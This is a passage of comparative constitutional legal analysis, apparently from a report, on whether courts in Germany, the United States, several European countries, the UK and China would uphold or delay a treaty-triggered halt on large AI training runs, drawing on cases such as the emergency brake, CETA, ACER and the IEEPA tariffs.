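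Another worry was that people could not tell from the statute alone whether they were breaking the law on a given night. The judges thought people could find out easily enough, because the Institute regularly published the rate on its website and state authorities had to announce the days the restrictions began and ended. A halt triggered by an unpublished report from a foreign agency would lack this protection.

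The threshold of 100 was open to argument, and the Court asked medical and scientific bodies whether the infection rate was a suitable indicator and whether 100 was a sensible level. But it did not demand certainty, because parliament may act on a "tenable assessment" of the available evidence when important interests are in danger and scientific knowledge is tentative. This standard would help a legislature choosing a score on a self-replication test, since nobody can prove that 80 percent is the right number.

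The infection rate also depended partly on how many people took tests, so it was no more exact than an AI model's test score might be. The judges did not consider this kind of imprecision enough to make the law unconstitutional.

The emergency brake applied to almost everyone in Germany, while an AI halt would affect very few German companies, because few could train a model large enough to fall under it. That could be a problem, because German law allows statutes aimed at particular persons only if there is a compelling need. A general ban on training models above a certain size should avoid this problem even if it applies to only one company at first, but a statute that named the company or described it too closely would not.

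### The institute that changed a definition on its website

Parliament later relied on the same institute in a different way. A law of December 2021 required staff in hospitals, care homes and similar places to prove that they had been vaccinated against COVID-19 or had recovered from it. The law defined "vaccinated" and "recovered" by reference to a government ordinance, in whatever version was then in force. From January 2022 the ordinance referred to the websites of the Robert Koch Institute and of the Paul Ehrlich Institute, which regulates vaccines. The Robert Koch Institute promptly cut the period for which a past infection counted as proof from six months to 90 days.

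This was a dynamic reference in two stages. Klostermann explains in *Die verfassungsrechtliche Problematik dynamischer Verweisungen im Medizinrecht* (2025) that legislatures like such references because science changes faster than statutes. Here, an agency could edit a web page and thereby change who was allowed to work in a hospital.

On February 10, 2022, the Federal Constitutional Court refused to suspend the law but questioned its reliance on the institutes' web pages. The court's final decision of April 27, *Proof of vaccination (COVID-19)* (2022), recounts these doubts. The judges were unsure whether the statute gave a sufficient basis for the web pages to bind the public. They also asked why, even if it did, the institutes should settle the definition when the government could already do so by ordinance.

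The Wissenschaftliche Dienste (2022), the Bundestag's research service, had examined similar problems in the ordinance: whether a web page satisfies the duty to publish laws officially, whether the government had quietly passed on a power that parliament had given to it alone, and whether the rule was specific enough. One day after the Constitutional Court voiced its doubts, a Bavarian administrative court went further and held in an interim ruling, VG Ansbach's *Verfassungswidrigkeit der COVID-19-Schutzmaßnahmen-Ausnahmenverordnung vom 14. Januar 2022* (2022), that the reference to the Robert Koch Institute's page was unconstitutional.

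Parliament amended the law without waiting for a final ruling. From March 19, the statute itself set the number of doses, the interval between them, and how long a past infection counted, which was still at most 90 days. The requirements barely changed, but parliament had now chosen them itself. The Constitutional Court upheld the amended law and treated the question about the websites as moot, so its doubts on that question carry less authority than a ruling would have.

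The April decision also explains that, under the essential matters doctrine, parliament itself must settle the questions that matter most for fundamental rights. It may leave further details to a government ordinance, but Article 80(1) of the Basic Law requires the statute to specify the content, purpose and scope of the power to issue one. The judges did not object to the amended law letting the government, with the Bundesrat's consent, depart from the listed requirements in line with current scientific findings. Germany can therefore update a technical definition without a new statute, as long as a body with constitutional authority to make rules adopts each change.

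### Prison sentences and the beef-labelling decision

The standard is stricter when a violation can lead to prison. Article 103(2) of the Basic Law allows punishment only for conduct that the law already defined as an offense when it was committed. German legislatures often use "blank" offenses, which set a penalty in one provision and describe the forbidden conduct in another. A blank offense is valid if it clearly identifies the provisions that fill it in and if people can foresee what they might be punished for, with more precision required for heavier penalties.

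In September 2016 the Constitutional Court struck down a blank offense in the statute on beef labelling. The statute threatened up to a year in prison for violating EU labelling rules, but only for violations that a federal ministry listed in an ordinance. The court objected that this let the ministry choose which violations were crimes, when deciding what deserves criminal punishment is parliament's job. It reached this result even though the EU rules themselves were public and binding, and in a matter that was trivial compared with a loss of control over AI.

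The emergency brake passed a milder version of the same test. Violations carried only fines, for which the judges require less precision than for criminal penalties. The statute itself described the forbidden conduct, and the Institute's figure determined only when and where it was forbidden.

A halt enforced with prison sentences would have to follow that model. The statute could forbid training above $10^{26}$ FLOP and let an expert report determine when the ban begins. It could not safely make it a crime to violate "any limit the Agency may set", because the Agency would then be defining the offense. A trigger that depends on the Agency's orders has the same weakness, since an engineer could not learn from the statute which training runs the Agency might forbid.

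### What the pattern means for the sample clauses

The finding trigger looks fairly secure in German law if the statute fixes both the test and the score. If the Agency could replace the test, the meaning of the statute's 80 percent score would change, and the clause would be more like the reference to the Institute's website than the emergency brake.

The judgment trigger is harder to classify. German law permits vague terms, even in criminal statutes, if courts can give them a reliable meaning by the usual methods of interpretation. "Unacceptable risk" may be clear enough, since judges interpret comparable terms in other laws on dangerous technology. But the sample clause makes the ban depend on the Agency's determination, so the Agency's view would count even if a German court understood the words differently. That would give the Agency much the same influence over what the law requires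 as editing a definition would.

None of the domestic cases involved a foreign expert. The Robert Koch Institute belongs to the German government, a minister answers for it in the Bundestag, and parliament can change its duties by statute. If an international agency reported the number, a challenger would draw on both lines of cases to argue that the trigger takes effect automatically, like the emergency brake, and has weak democratic legitimacy, like the CETA committee. The best answer is that the CETA judges worried about a body that could change the rules, and an agency that reports a score under a test chosen by the Bundestag changes no rules.

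## How do other constitutions answer?

Most other constitutions let an international body's decision bind people at home, but they differ in how many legislators must agree first. Denmark and Norway require very large majorities, while the Netherlands usually requires only an ordinary one. France and Ireland may have to amend their constitutions. In Britain and China, no court can strike down a statute for giving too much power away, which makes a halt law easy to pass and repeal.

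### Denmark and Norway

Section 20 of the Danish constitution lets parliament transfer powers to an international body by statute if five sixths of all members (150 of 179) agree. If a bill wins only an ordinary majority, the government can put it to a referendum. The bill then passes unless a majority of those voting reject it and the votes against it amount to at least 30 percent of the electorate. In 2014 the government could not get five sixths for joining a European patent court, so it held a referendum and won with about 62 percent of the vote.

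Even a five-sixths majority in the Danish parliament cannot approve every transfer of power. In a 1998 case about the EU's Maastricht Treaty, the Danish Supreme Court held that a statute transferring powers must define them, though broad categories are enough, and that the outside body may not decide how far its own powers extend. An AI agency that could extend a halt to cover new kinds of computing at its own discretion would probably fail that test.

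Article 115 of the Norwegian constitution requires three quarters of the votes in parliament, the Storting, to transfer powers to an international body, with at least two thirds of members present. The Storting has used it for only two treaty decisions, in 1992 and 2016. More often it relies on Article 26, under which an ordinary majority can consent to a treaty. That article does not mention transfers of power, but the Storting and the courts accept that it covers transfers "of limited significance".

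The Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2023-2030-P* (2023) shows how far this exception goes. Norway is outside the EU but belongs to its single market, and in 2018 the Storting accepted EU energy rules that set up the agency ACER. If national regulators cannot agree on how to run a cross-border power cable, ACER can decide for them. For Norway, the EFTA Surveillance Authority makes the formal decision, but it is expected to adopt ACER's draft almost unchanged. The decision goes to Norway's energy regulator, which then gives the grid company binding instructions. The Storting rejected, by 72 votes to 24, a proposal to require a three-quarters majority, and consented to the rules by ordinary majority. The campaign group No to the EU sued.

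All seventeen justices upheld the vote. They first had to decide whether Norway had transferred any power, since the foreign authority could address its decisions only to a Norwegian regulator. A decision that Norwegian officials still have to carry out is normally just an international obligation. But this regulator had to follow the authority's decisions, and the government was not allowed to instruct the regulator. The justices agreed that this was a transfer, although at the very edge of the concept.

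This matters for any halt law that relies on a confirming act. If a Norwegian safety institute had to carry out a treaty body's decisions and took no orders from ministers, its signature would not keep the decision under Norwegian control. A minister's signature probably would.

The justices then found the transfer minor. It covered technical questions in a narrow field, applied only when regulators disagreed or jointly asked for a decision, and directly affected very few companies. ACER could not set electricity prices or order new cables. The foreign authority could demand information directly from Norwegian companies and fine them up to 1 percent of turnover, but only for one limited purpose.

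A finding trigger would do fairly well by these criteria, because it needs only expert measurement and would affect few Norwegian developers. A judgment trigger would do worse, because the court gives more weight to powers that involve "broader societal assessments", such as how much risk to accept. The court also considers whether Norway takes part in the body's decisions and can correct their bad effects.

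Article 115 of Norway's constitution covers only organizations that Norway belongs to or will join. Norway would therefore need a constitutional amendment to give more than minor powers to a council run by the United States and China that it had not joined, and the Storting cannot adopt an amendment until after the next election.

No to the EU also wanted the court to count earlier transfers of power in the same field. The justices acknowledged the risk that many small transfers could add up to a large one, but held that the Storting has no general duty to consider them together. A treaty that began with reporting and later added pauses might therefore never need a three-quarters majority, though the court left room for exceptions. The lawsuit took almost five years, and the energy rules applied for most of that time.

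### The Netherlands

The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips, so its law would matter a great deal to a treaty that restricted chip production as well as training. Its constitution is the most permissive of those considered here. Article 92 allows a treaty to confer legislative, executive and judicial powers on international institutions. Parliament must approve the treaty, usually by ordinary majority, though Article 91 also permits tacit approval. A treaty that conflicts with the constitution needs two thirds of the votes cast in each chamber.

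Article 93 of the Dutch constitution lets a decision of an international institution bind people and companies directly once the government has published it, if its content is suited to binding them. Article 94 forbids courts to apply a Dutch statute that conflicts with such a decision, and Article 120 forbids them to review whether treaties and acts of parliament are constitutional. A sufficiently precise order from a treaty body could therefore bind ASML without a Dutch statute or a confirming act, although a prison sentence for disobeying it would still need a basis in criminal law. The American court in the ozone case thought roughly this kind of arrangement would raise serious constitutional questions.

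### France

France's Constitutional Council can examine a treaty before ratification at the request of the president, the prime minister, the head of either chamber, or sixty members of either chamber. If it finds a clause unconstitutional, Article 54 requires France to amend the constitution before ratifying. The Council objects to clauses that affect "the essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty".

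The EU's Treaty of Amsterdam let member governments switch from unanimous to majority voting on asylum and immigration after five years. In December 1997, France's Constitutional Council held that this required amending the French constitution, because France would lose its veto without ratifying anything at the time of the switch. Ten years later, it reached the same conclusion about similar clauses in the Treaty of Lisbon.

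The German judges required a separate parliamentary decision for each switch, whereas France amended its constitution once, in advance. If an AI treaty let its council lower computing thresholds by majority vote, the French method would take longer at the start but less time afterwards.

An amendment must pass both chambers in identical terms and then win either a referendum or three fifths of the votes cast in a joint session. This took almost thirteen months after the 1997 decision but less than seven weeks after the Lisbon decision, so a determined government can get an amendment through quickly.

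An AI halt might not need an amendment, since regulating computing is less central to sovereignty than border control or defense. Inspections might be more likely to need one. In 1999 the Constitutional Council required an amendment before France could join the International Criminal Court, partly because the court's prosecutor could investigate on French soil without French officials present.

### Ireland and the CETA case

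In Ireland, where several large AI companies have their European headquarters, a treaty becomes domestic law only through an act of the Oireachtas, the parliament (Article 29.6 of the constitution). A treaty that costs public money also needs a vote of the Dáil, the lower house (Oireachtas, *Bill Digest of the Arbitration (Amendment) Bill 2025*, 2025).

In 2021 Patrick Costello, a Green member of the Dáil, sued to stop his own government from ratifying CETA, the EU's trade agreement with Canada. He objected to the power of CETA's Joint Committee to issue interpretations that bind the investment tribunals, whereas the German judges had worried that the committee could amend the agreement.

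The Irish Supreme Court ruled for Costello by four votes to three in November 2022, but on grounds other than the committee's power. Doyle (2023) reports in *Constitutional Identity, Legal Autonomy, and Sovereignty* that a majority rejected the argument that this power infringed democracy and sovereignty. Chief Justice O'Donnell found no breach of Article 15.2, which reserves lawmaking to the Oireachtas. Justice Gerard Hogan (2022) disagreed in *Costello v The Government of Ireland, Ireland and the Attorney General*. He called a binding interpretation "a form of quasi-legislation" that in practice amended the agreement, and objected that the Dáil would have no chance to consent first.

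The four judges in the majority objected to how Ireland would enforce the tribunals' awards. If a tribunal ordered Ireland to compensate a Canadian investor, the Arbitration Act 2010 would oblige the High Court to enforce the award almost automatically. Hogan compared the act to a "makeshift pontoon bridge" from international law into Irish law. Six of the seven judges agreed that Ireland could ratify CETA if parliament let the High Court refuse awards that seriously compromised Ireland's constitutional identity or its duties under EU law.

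Doyle finds the reasoning hard to follow. Of the four judges who ruled against ratification, one thought enforceable awards were unacceptable in any case, and three thought the proposed amendment would solve the problem. So no single objection had majority support. He also points out that an award would come before an Irish court only if the government had refused to pay what it owed.

These criticisms are persuasive, but an Irish halt law that made judges enforce a foreign agency's orders without any power to refuse would still invite the same challenge. Doyle also reads earlier cases as barring Ireland from giving an outside body the power to make laws that apply in the country, unless the people approve an amendment by referendum. A ban written by the Oireachtas that takes effect when an agency reports a score should be safer.

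Parliament took more than three and a half years to adopt the court's solution. The Oireachtas' *Arbitration (Amendment) Act 2026* (2026) makes awards under CETA and similar agreements enforceable only with the High Court's leave, which the High Court must refuse if enforcement would compromise the constitutional order or the autonomy of EU law. The president signed the act in June. According to the Government of Ireland's *Arbitration (Amendment) Bill signed into law* (2026), the act would allow Ireland to ratify CETA.

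Lynn Boylan, a Sinn Féin member of the European Parliament, sued the government within days (Western People, *Sinn Féin MEP sues Government over EU-Canada trade deal law*, 2026). The government promised a day's notice before ratifying the trade deal (Waterford News & Star, *Agreement reached on hearing over EU-Canada trade dispute*). The High Court began hearing the case in October (The Irish Times, *High Court begins hearing Sinn Féin MEP’s challenge to EU-Canada free trade*, 2026).

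### Britain and China

British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament, so Parliament may let an outside body's decisions take effect in British law on whatever terms it likes. It has done this for shipping through section 306A of the Merchant Shipping Act 1995, added in 2015, which lets ministers write regulations that refer to an international instrument "as modified from time to time". When the treaty's members change a technical rule, the British regulation changes with it. A halt law could use the same kind of dynamic reference for computing thresholds.

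Ratification is also easy because Parliament does not have to vote in favor. The government lays the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days and may ratify if neither house objects. However, a halt would still need an ordinary statute to bind companies.

Courts can still quash regulations that go beyond what a statute allows. In *Ahmed v. HM Treasury* (2010), the UK Supreme Court considered an order that froze the assets of anyone a UN committee had listed as linked to al-Qaeda or the Taliban. An order trigger would similarly stop any developer a treaty body named. Ministers had relied on a 1946 act that allowed any measures that seemed "necessary or expedient" to carry out Security Council decisions. The court held that such general words did not allow ministers to freeze people's property without an effective way to challenge the listing. It quashed a related order on terrorism the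 same day, and two weeks later Parliament passed a statute to keep the freezes under that order in force. In Britain, a vaguely drafted statute can delay a halt, but Parliament can fix the law quickly.

Article 67 of China's constitution lets the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratify and abrogate treaties and important agreements. The committee decides by a majority of all its members. Under the same article, it can also interpret the constitution and statutes, and no court can overrule it. Constitutional law would therefore be little obstacle if China's leaders wanted to accept a treaty body's decisions on AI training.

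Article 31 of China's Foreign Relations Law of 2023 provides that carrying out a treaty must not harm the country's sovereignty, security or public interest. Officials who disliked a particular halt could invoke that article to avoid carrying it out, without leaving the treaty.

### Easy to accept, easy to reverse

Britain has reversed a much larger grant of power. Its European Communities Act of 1972 gave effect to rights and duties "from time to time created or arising" under the EU treaties. For decades, British courts set aside statutes that conflicted with EU law, even those passed after the act. Parliament repealed the act by an ordinary majority in 2018, effective January 2020.

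A more recent example is Ireland's "Triple Lock", under which the government could send more than twelve troops abroad only with the Dáil's approval and a UN mandate. The law therefore depended partly on an outside body's decision. In October 2026 the Dáil voted 79 to 71 to abolish the rule (Burne, 2026, *Dáil votes to abolish the Triple Lock by 79 votes to 71*). A legislature could likewise abolish a halt that depended on a foreign agency's finding once the halt became inconvenient.

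Requiring a high majority to join an international body does not necessarily make leaving harder. Denmark can generally take back transferred powers by ordinary statute, and in April 2023 Norway's parliament rejected a motion to leave ACER. The Netherlands is the exception, because Dutch courts must apply a directly binding treaty decision even over a later statute. While the treaty is in force, the Dutch parliament therefore cannot override a halt by statute. It would have to approve withdrawal from the treaty and wait out any notice period, and ASML would remain bound in the meantime.

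### The EU's limit on delegation

The EU, which may sign an AI treaty itself, has its own rule on delegating power to other bodies. In *Meroni v. High Authority* (1958), an Italian steel company challenged a levy on scrap metal. The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let two bodies set up under Belgian private law run the levy scheme. The European Court of Justice held that the Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use a court could check against objective criteria. It could not delegate wide discretion over policy, because the delegate's choices would then replace its own.

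The court applied this rule more generously in 2014. After the financial crisis, the EU had let its securities agency ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) if markets or financial stability were under threat. Britain argued that this gave the agency too much discretion. The court disagreed, because the agency could act only if the threat crossed borders and national regulators had failed to deal with it, and it had to consult others and review each ban at least every three months.

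This is an encouraging precedent for a judgment trigger. An expert agency could decide that a danger existed and impose a ban directly on private firms, because the law specified the conditions and limited the duration. An order trigger without conditions would still violate *Meroni*.

Both cases concerned bodies inside Europe's own legal system. In a 1977 opinion on a fund for inland shipping, the court avoided deciding whether the EU's predecessor could give wider powers to an international body, because the fund's powers were narrow and executive. The EU has since created stronger treaty bodies. *Delegation to treaty bodies in EU agreements* (2018) argues that CETA's committees exercise public power even though their decisions do not directly bind companies. Once the Council settles the EU's position, a committee's decision usually binds the EU without a vote in any parliament. If an AI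 treaty used the same procedure, a new threshold could bind the EU quickly.

### The rules compared

| Country | Rule | Majority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Section 20 allows transfers that a statute defines | Five sixths of all members, or an ordinary majority and a referendum |
| Norway | Article 115 covers bodies Norway belongs to or will join; Article 26 covers minor transfers | Three quarters of votes under Article 115; ordinary majority under Article 26 |
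| Netherlands | Article 92 lets treaties confer legislative, executive and judicial powers | Ordinary majority; two thirds of votes if the treaty conflicts with the constitution |
| France | Article 54 requires an amendment before ratification if a clause is unconstitutional | Ordinary majority; for an amendment, three fifths of votes in joint session or a referendum |
| Ireland | Article 29.6 requires a statute before a treaty has domestic effect | Ordinary majority; a referendum for an amendment |
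| United Kingdom | Parliament may adopt international texts as they change | Ordinary majority for the statute |
| China | Article 67 gives treaty decisions to the Standing Committee | Majority of all committee members |

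## Would these limits block or delay an AI training halt?

The limits would probably block a halt that a foreign body could order directly, but not one that begins when a foreign body reports a test score set in advance. Lawsuits in Germany would mostly delay the treaty's ratification, possibly for years. In the United States, they would mostly come after the halt had begun, and the tariff litigation of 2025 and 2026 suggests that judges might leave a halt in force for months while deciding whether it was lawful.

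### The three clauses in American and German courts

The table gives the most likely outcome for each sample clause. A court "reads down" a clause when it interprets the clause narrowly enough to avoid striking it down. A "foreign finder" here means an international agency or network whose decision takes effect without any action by an American or German official.

| Clause | US, foreign finder | US, CAISI | Germany, foreign finder | Germany, German institute |
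|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding trigger | Probably stands | Stands | Probably stands | Stands |
| Judgment trigger | Probably falls | Probably stands, perhaps read down | Probably read down | Probably stands |
| Order trigger | Falls | Probably falls as written | Falls | Probably falls as written |

The predictions for foreign bodies are much less firm than those for national institutes. They depend on analogies, because no American or German court seems to have ruled on a law that lets foreign experts trigger a ban on private companies.

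If CAISI reports the score, the finding trigger is about as safe as a law with such large effects can be, even under Justice Gorsuch's stricter test. If a foreign agency reports it, it is unclear whether an American official must approve the report before companies have to obey. The 1939 tobacco case supports the clause, although in that case an American secretary had wanted the rule in the first place. The odds seem to be about two to one in the clause's favor.

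German judges would start from the pandemic "emergency brake" law, which they upheld although its restrictions took effect automatically at a published infection rate. Those restrictions also ended automatically when infections fell, whereas the halt in the sample clause would last until the Bundestag repealed it. Judges could accept the automatic trigger and still find that an indefinite ban restricts companies more than the danger justifies. If a foreign body decides whether the trigger has been met, challengers could also argue that Germany transfers a sovereign power when it ratifies, as it did with the NATO missiles. An approval act that spelled out the test and the score should meet that objection.

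Who makes the finding matters most for the judgment trigger. Congress could probably give this decision to CAISI under the Supreme Court's current test, although judges might require CAISI to show that the risk is significant. That narrow reading would not save the clause if a foreign agency made the decision, because it would improve the standard but no American official could overrule the agency applying it. The prediction that the clause would fail in that case is the least certain in the table. The government could point to the 1970 drug law, which has turned UN decisions into American crimes for half a century, and at least one justice, Kavanaugh, would give Congress more room in foreign affairs.

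German judges often let a treaty go ahead on conditions, as they did with the Treaty of Lisbon and CETA. Here they might require that a German representative can block a determination, or that Germany can leave the treaty quickly. A 1978 Constitutional Court ruling on nuclear power is a good precedent for a German institute. The court upheld a statute under which authorities may license a reactor only if the operator takes the precautions required by current science and technology. The judges let parliament leave much of the risk assessment to the executive because detailed rules would soon have been out of date.

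A law that let an international body order a halt would almost certainly be unconstitutional in both the United States and Germany. American companies would have to obey an order that no American official had approved, under a clause that set no standard for issuing it. If the German statute punished violations of such orders with prison, an outside body would be defining crimes, which the beef-labelling decision did not allow even a federal ministry to do. EU sanctions work in a similar way, but Germany can veto them.

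Putting a national institute in charge would remove only some of these problems. Regulators in both countries often order companies to stop dangerous activities, but the statutes they act under specify what counts as dangerous. The sample order clause doesn't specify this, so courts would uphold it only if they could find a standard elsewhere in the statute, and American judges are fairly willing to look for one.

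The treaty arrangement that Scholefield and colleagues recommend would therefore probably be constitutional if CAISI judged American models. It would be more open to challenge if the institutes could also revise the computing threshold, as the paper recommends, because they would then decide which companies the law covers. An American statute that required companies to directly obey the pause orders in the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* would probably be unconstitutional.

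A court might strike down only the trigger and leave the prohibition in the statute. That would still end the halt, because nothing could then activate the prohibition.

### When could anyone sue?

American federal courts decide only actual disputes. A plaintiff has to show harm that has happened or is imminent, and judges dismiss cases brought too early as "unripe". A dormant law may therefore go unreviewed until someone activates it.

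The closest example is the Ninth Circuit's *Coons v. Lew* (2014). The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created a 15-member board to hold down spending on Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. Like a halt, the board's main duty was dormant, and it would begin only if Medicare's chief actuary determined that spending would grow faster than projected. The board would then have to recommend savings, and the health secretary would have to carry them out unless Congress passed a substitute.

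Eric Novack, an orthopedic surgeon in Arizona, argued that Congress had given away legislative power. Medicare supplied 12.5 percent of his practice's income from patient care, and he expected the board to cut the rates it paid. The trial judge rejected the constitutional argument on the merits, but the appeals court ruled that he had no power to consider it and ordered him to dismiss the claim. Supreme Court precedent requires a future injury to be "certainly impending", and the board could not recommend lower rates for doctors before 2019 and might never do so. Novack also argued that the health care market would react in advance, but he could not point to any loss so far.

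The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The board had no members at the time, and the conditions for it to act had not arisen, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *Court Declines Medicare Payment Board Challenge*. A lawyer for the plaintiffs said they were "in a holding pattern" and would sue again once the board acted. The board never acted, and Congress abolished it in 2018 with the constitutional question still open.

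An AI company that challenged a dormant halt would have the same difficulty. It would have to show that the Agency was about to report a score of 80 percent, and by then the halt might be days away.

One exception, though, could help AI companies a great deal. The Ninth Circuit noted that a person can sometimes sue simply for being under the authority of an unconstitutional body, as the Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which concerned the Federal Election Commission. This did not help Novack because the Medicare board had no authority over doctors. But both AI treaty proposals would put large training runs under supervision from the beginning, and under the draft treaty the agency would receive all the training code. If an American statute required this, companies would be under the body's authority long before any halt and could probably challenge its constitutional status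 then. It is less clear that judges would review the halt itself at that stage, because a plaintiff usually has to show harm separately for each claim.

A company could also sue early if the dormant law was already costing it money. In 1925 the Supreme Court ruled against an Oregon law that required children to attend public schools, more than a year before the law was due to start. The Court could rule that early because private schools were already losing pupils. An AI developer that lost a data center loan over a dormant halt could make a similar argument, though its case would be somewhat weaker because a dormant halt, unlike the Oregon law, has no definite starting date.

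In Germany, a voter can challenge an approval act much earlier, as soon as both chambers have passed it and before the federal president signs and publishes it. In its order on the EU recovery fund, the German Federal Constitutional Court (2021) explained that Germany might otherwise take on treaty obligations it could not fulfill without violating its constitution.

A complaint can still fail if it is poorly argued. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 23 June 2021* turned away complaints about a planned European patent court. One complainant objected that the judges' renewable six-year terms might make them less independent. The Constitutional Court replied that the right to vote protects only democracy, and that he had not explained how the judges' terms affected democracy.

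An early German ruling would not prevent every later challenge. As in the bond-purchase case, voters could complain years after ratification that an AI agency had exceeded its powers.

German law also resembles American law more closely when the halt is in an ordinary statute. A company that challenges such a statute normally has to show that the statute already harms it or forces it to make irreversible decisions now, such as whether to build a data center. It also has only one year after the statute enters into force to complain directly to the Constitutional Court. If the halt began after that, the company would have to start in an ordinary court, which could refer the statute to the Constitutional Court.

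### How judges decide what happens in the meantime

A full case can take years, so interim orders may matter more than the final ruling. An American judge deciding whether to suspend a law considers whether the challenger is likely to win and whether waiting would cause the challenger harm that no later ruling could repair. The judge also weighs that harm against the harm to the government and considers the public interest. Appeals courts consider much the same factors when the losing side asks them to suspend a ruling.

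A laboratory would have a good argument that a halt causes irreparable harm. An importer can recover an unlawful tariff, but a laboratory can't recover the months it lost while foreign competitors kept training. The government would reply that nobody can recall a model that has escaped human control. Judges would then probably look closely at the evidence of danger and at which side was likely to win. A company challenging a finding trigger would probably have to keep its training halted during the case, while one challenging a foreign agency's order might resume training within weeks.

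German constitutional judges reject a request to suspend a measure if the underlying complaint is inadmissible or plainly hopeless. Otherwise they mostly leave aside who is likely to win and compare the damage from suspending a measure that later proves valid with the damage from allowing one that later proves invalid. They need especially weighty reasons to suspend a statute, and even weightier ones if the suspension would affect foreign policy.

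If a complaint against an approval act concerns the protected constitutional core, the judges quickly assess its merits, because ratification might make a violation permanent. They stop the act if they think a violation is highly likely. They don't make this assessment if the complaint is only that an EU body has exceeded its powers, because a later judgment can still make the body's act inapplicable in Germany.

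### The recovery fund: four weeks

The Bundestag approved the EU's €750 billion borrowing plan on March 25, 2021, and the Bundesrat consented the next day. More than 2,200 people had joined a complaint, and the Federal Constitutional Court ordered the federal president that same day not to sign the act. Presidents usually wait voluntarily in such cases. Verfassungsblog's *A Relieving Decision* (2021) attributes the formal order to unclear communication between the Court and the president's office.

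On April 15 the judges let the act proceed after weighing the risks of blocking it against the risks of allowing it, according to the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful application for preliminary injunction* (2021). If they blocked the fund until a final judgment, the aid might come too late to repair the pandemic's economic damage, and Germany's relations with its partners would suffer. If they let the act proceed and it later proved unconstitutional, Germany might in theory owe €21 billion a year until 2058, but only if every other member state refused to pay. Both chambers of parliament thought this unrealistic, and the EU Court could still declare the borrowing void.

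The president signed on April 23. According to the Federal Constitutional Court, the borrowing decision took effect on June 1 and the first payments followed on June 28. The lawsuit delayed the signature by about four weeks but probably did not delay the fund, since the decision needed every member state's approval and took effect more than a month after Germany had finished approving it. The final judgment came in December 2022, about twenty months after the interim ruling.

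Supporters of an AI treaty could make the same argument, that the danger might arrive before a final judgment. Their position would be weaker if the treaty gave an agency open-ended powers, because fixed limits helped the EU's borrowing pass the quick assessment.

### The tariffs: almost nine months after the first ruling

President Trump first used the emergency powers law to impose tariffs on February 1, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. On May 28, the Court of International Trade, which handles customs disputes, ruled the tariffs unlawful. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court above it, suspended that ruling the next day, as the law firm Wiley reports in *CIT Strikes Down Trump’s IEEPA Tariffs, Federal Circuit Grants Temporary Stay* (2025).

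A trial court in Washington, D.C., also ruled for two small companies but suspended its own order during the appeal, according to Crowell & Moring's *Update on Parallel Federal Court Cases Reviewing IEEPA* (2025). (The Supreme Court later had their case dismissed because they had sued in the wrong court.)

On June 10 the Federal Circuit extended its suspension for the rest of the appeal, concluding briefly that this was "warranted under the circumstances" (Fed Circuit Blog, 2025). The order in *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump* (2025) also sped up the case by sending it straight to the full court and planning a hearing for July 31. On August 29 the court agreed that the tariffs were unlawful but kept them in place while the case continued, as Bloomberg Law's *Will Trump Tariffs Survive Lawsuits?* (2025) reports.

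The Supreme Court took the case on September 9, heard it on November 5 and ruled against the tariffs on February 20, 2026. Customs officers stopped collecting them four days later, according to Thompson Hine's *IEEPA-Based Tariffs Ending February 24, 2026* (2026).

Importers kept paying the tariffs for almost nine months after the first of three courts found them unlawful. They had paid about $129 billion by December 10, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Potential Refunds of Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act*. On March 4 the trade court ordered customs officials to recalculate what importers owed without the unlawful duties, at least for shipments whose bills were not yet final (International Trade Insights, *IEEPA duties*).

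If judges treated a halt as they treated the tariffs, it would begin on time despite American litigation and continue for months, even if the Supreme Court eventually struck it down. A pause that long might give the treaty's supporters most of what they wanted from a particular activation. But the tariffs are an imperfect guide, partly because refunds made the importers' losses easier to repair.

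The Supreme Court can also move much faster. On December 18, 2024, it agreed to hear the challenge to the law banning TikTok, and it upheld the law on January 17, 2025, two days before the ban was due to start. A challenge to an AI halt could be at least as urgent, so the companies might get a final ruling within weeks.

### Why limits on nationwide injunctions would not help much

In *Trump v. CASA*, decided on June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that federal courts probably lack the power to block a government policy for everyone. An injunction, a court order to act or stop acting, should go no further than necessary to protect the people who sued. Most of a policy that affects millions of people can therefore stay in force. A tariff, for example, continues to apply to every importer who has not sued.

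A halt would apply to only a handful of companies, all of which could afford to sue. If they sued together and won an injunction, it could free every laboratory the halt was meant to stop and still comply with *CASA*. If only one company won, its competitors would have good reason to file the same claim immediately. Even one exemption could defeat the purpose of the halt, because a single training run might produce a dangerous model.

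A narrow injunction may even be easier to get. The Washington judge in the tariff case rejected the government's warnings about foreign policy partly because his order covered only two companies, according to Steptoe's *Legal Challenges to Global Tariffs Escalate*. To oppose one, the government would have to explain why a single AI company matters more than two importers, which should not be difficult if the evidence of danger is good.

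The companies would bring separate claims that the halt took their property without compensation, restricted their speech or, in Germany, violated their freedom to pursue an occupation.

### The patent court: six years

The Unified Patent Court shows how long it can take to repair a defect in ratification. EU countries signed the agreement to create the court on February 19, 2013. The Bundestag approved it unanimously on March 10, 2017, but with only about 35 members present. On March 31, one person filed a complaint, according to Hilge and Klopschinski's *The German Law Ratifying the Agreement on a Unified Patent Court*.

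The German Federal Constitutional Court took almost three years to rule. On February 13, 2020, it declared the approval act void for lack of a two-thirds majority. *Act of Approval to the Agreement on a Unified Patent Court* (2020) explains that Article 23 applied because the agreement was closely tied to the EU. The agreement also moved cases from German courts to an international one, which in substance changed the Basic Law's rules on who exercises judicial power, so an ordinary majority was not enough.

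Three justices dissented, warning that lawmakers would now seek a two-thirds majority for almost every transfer connected with the EU, just to avoid a lawsuit. They also said the ruling extended the two-thirds requirement to transfers that had previously needed only an ordinary law under Article 24(1).

An AI agency that only measured models would not replace any German court. A treaty tribunal with the sole power to hear companies' appeals might, and the treaty could then need a two-thirds majority if the EU was closely involved. The Bundestag's 2017 vote on the Unified Patent Court fell short of two thirds because too few members attended. The vote was unanimous, which suggests that political support was not the problem, but the Bundestag did not vote again until late 2020.

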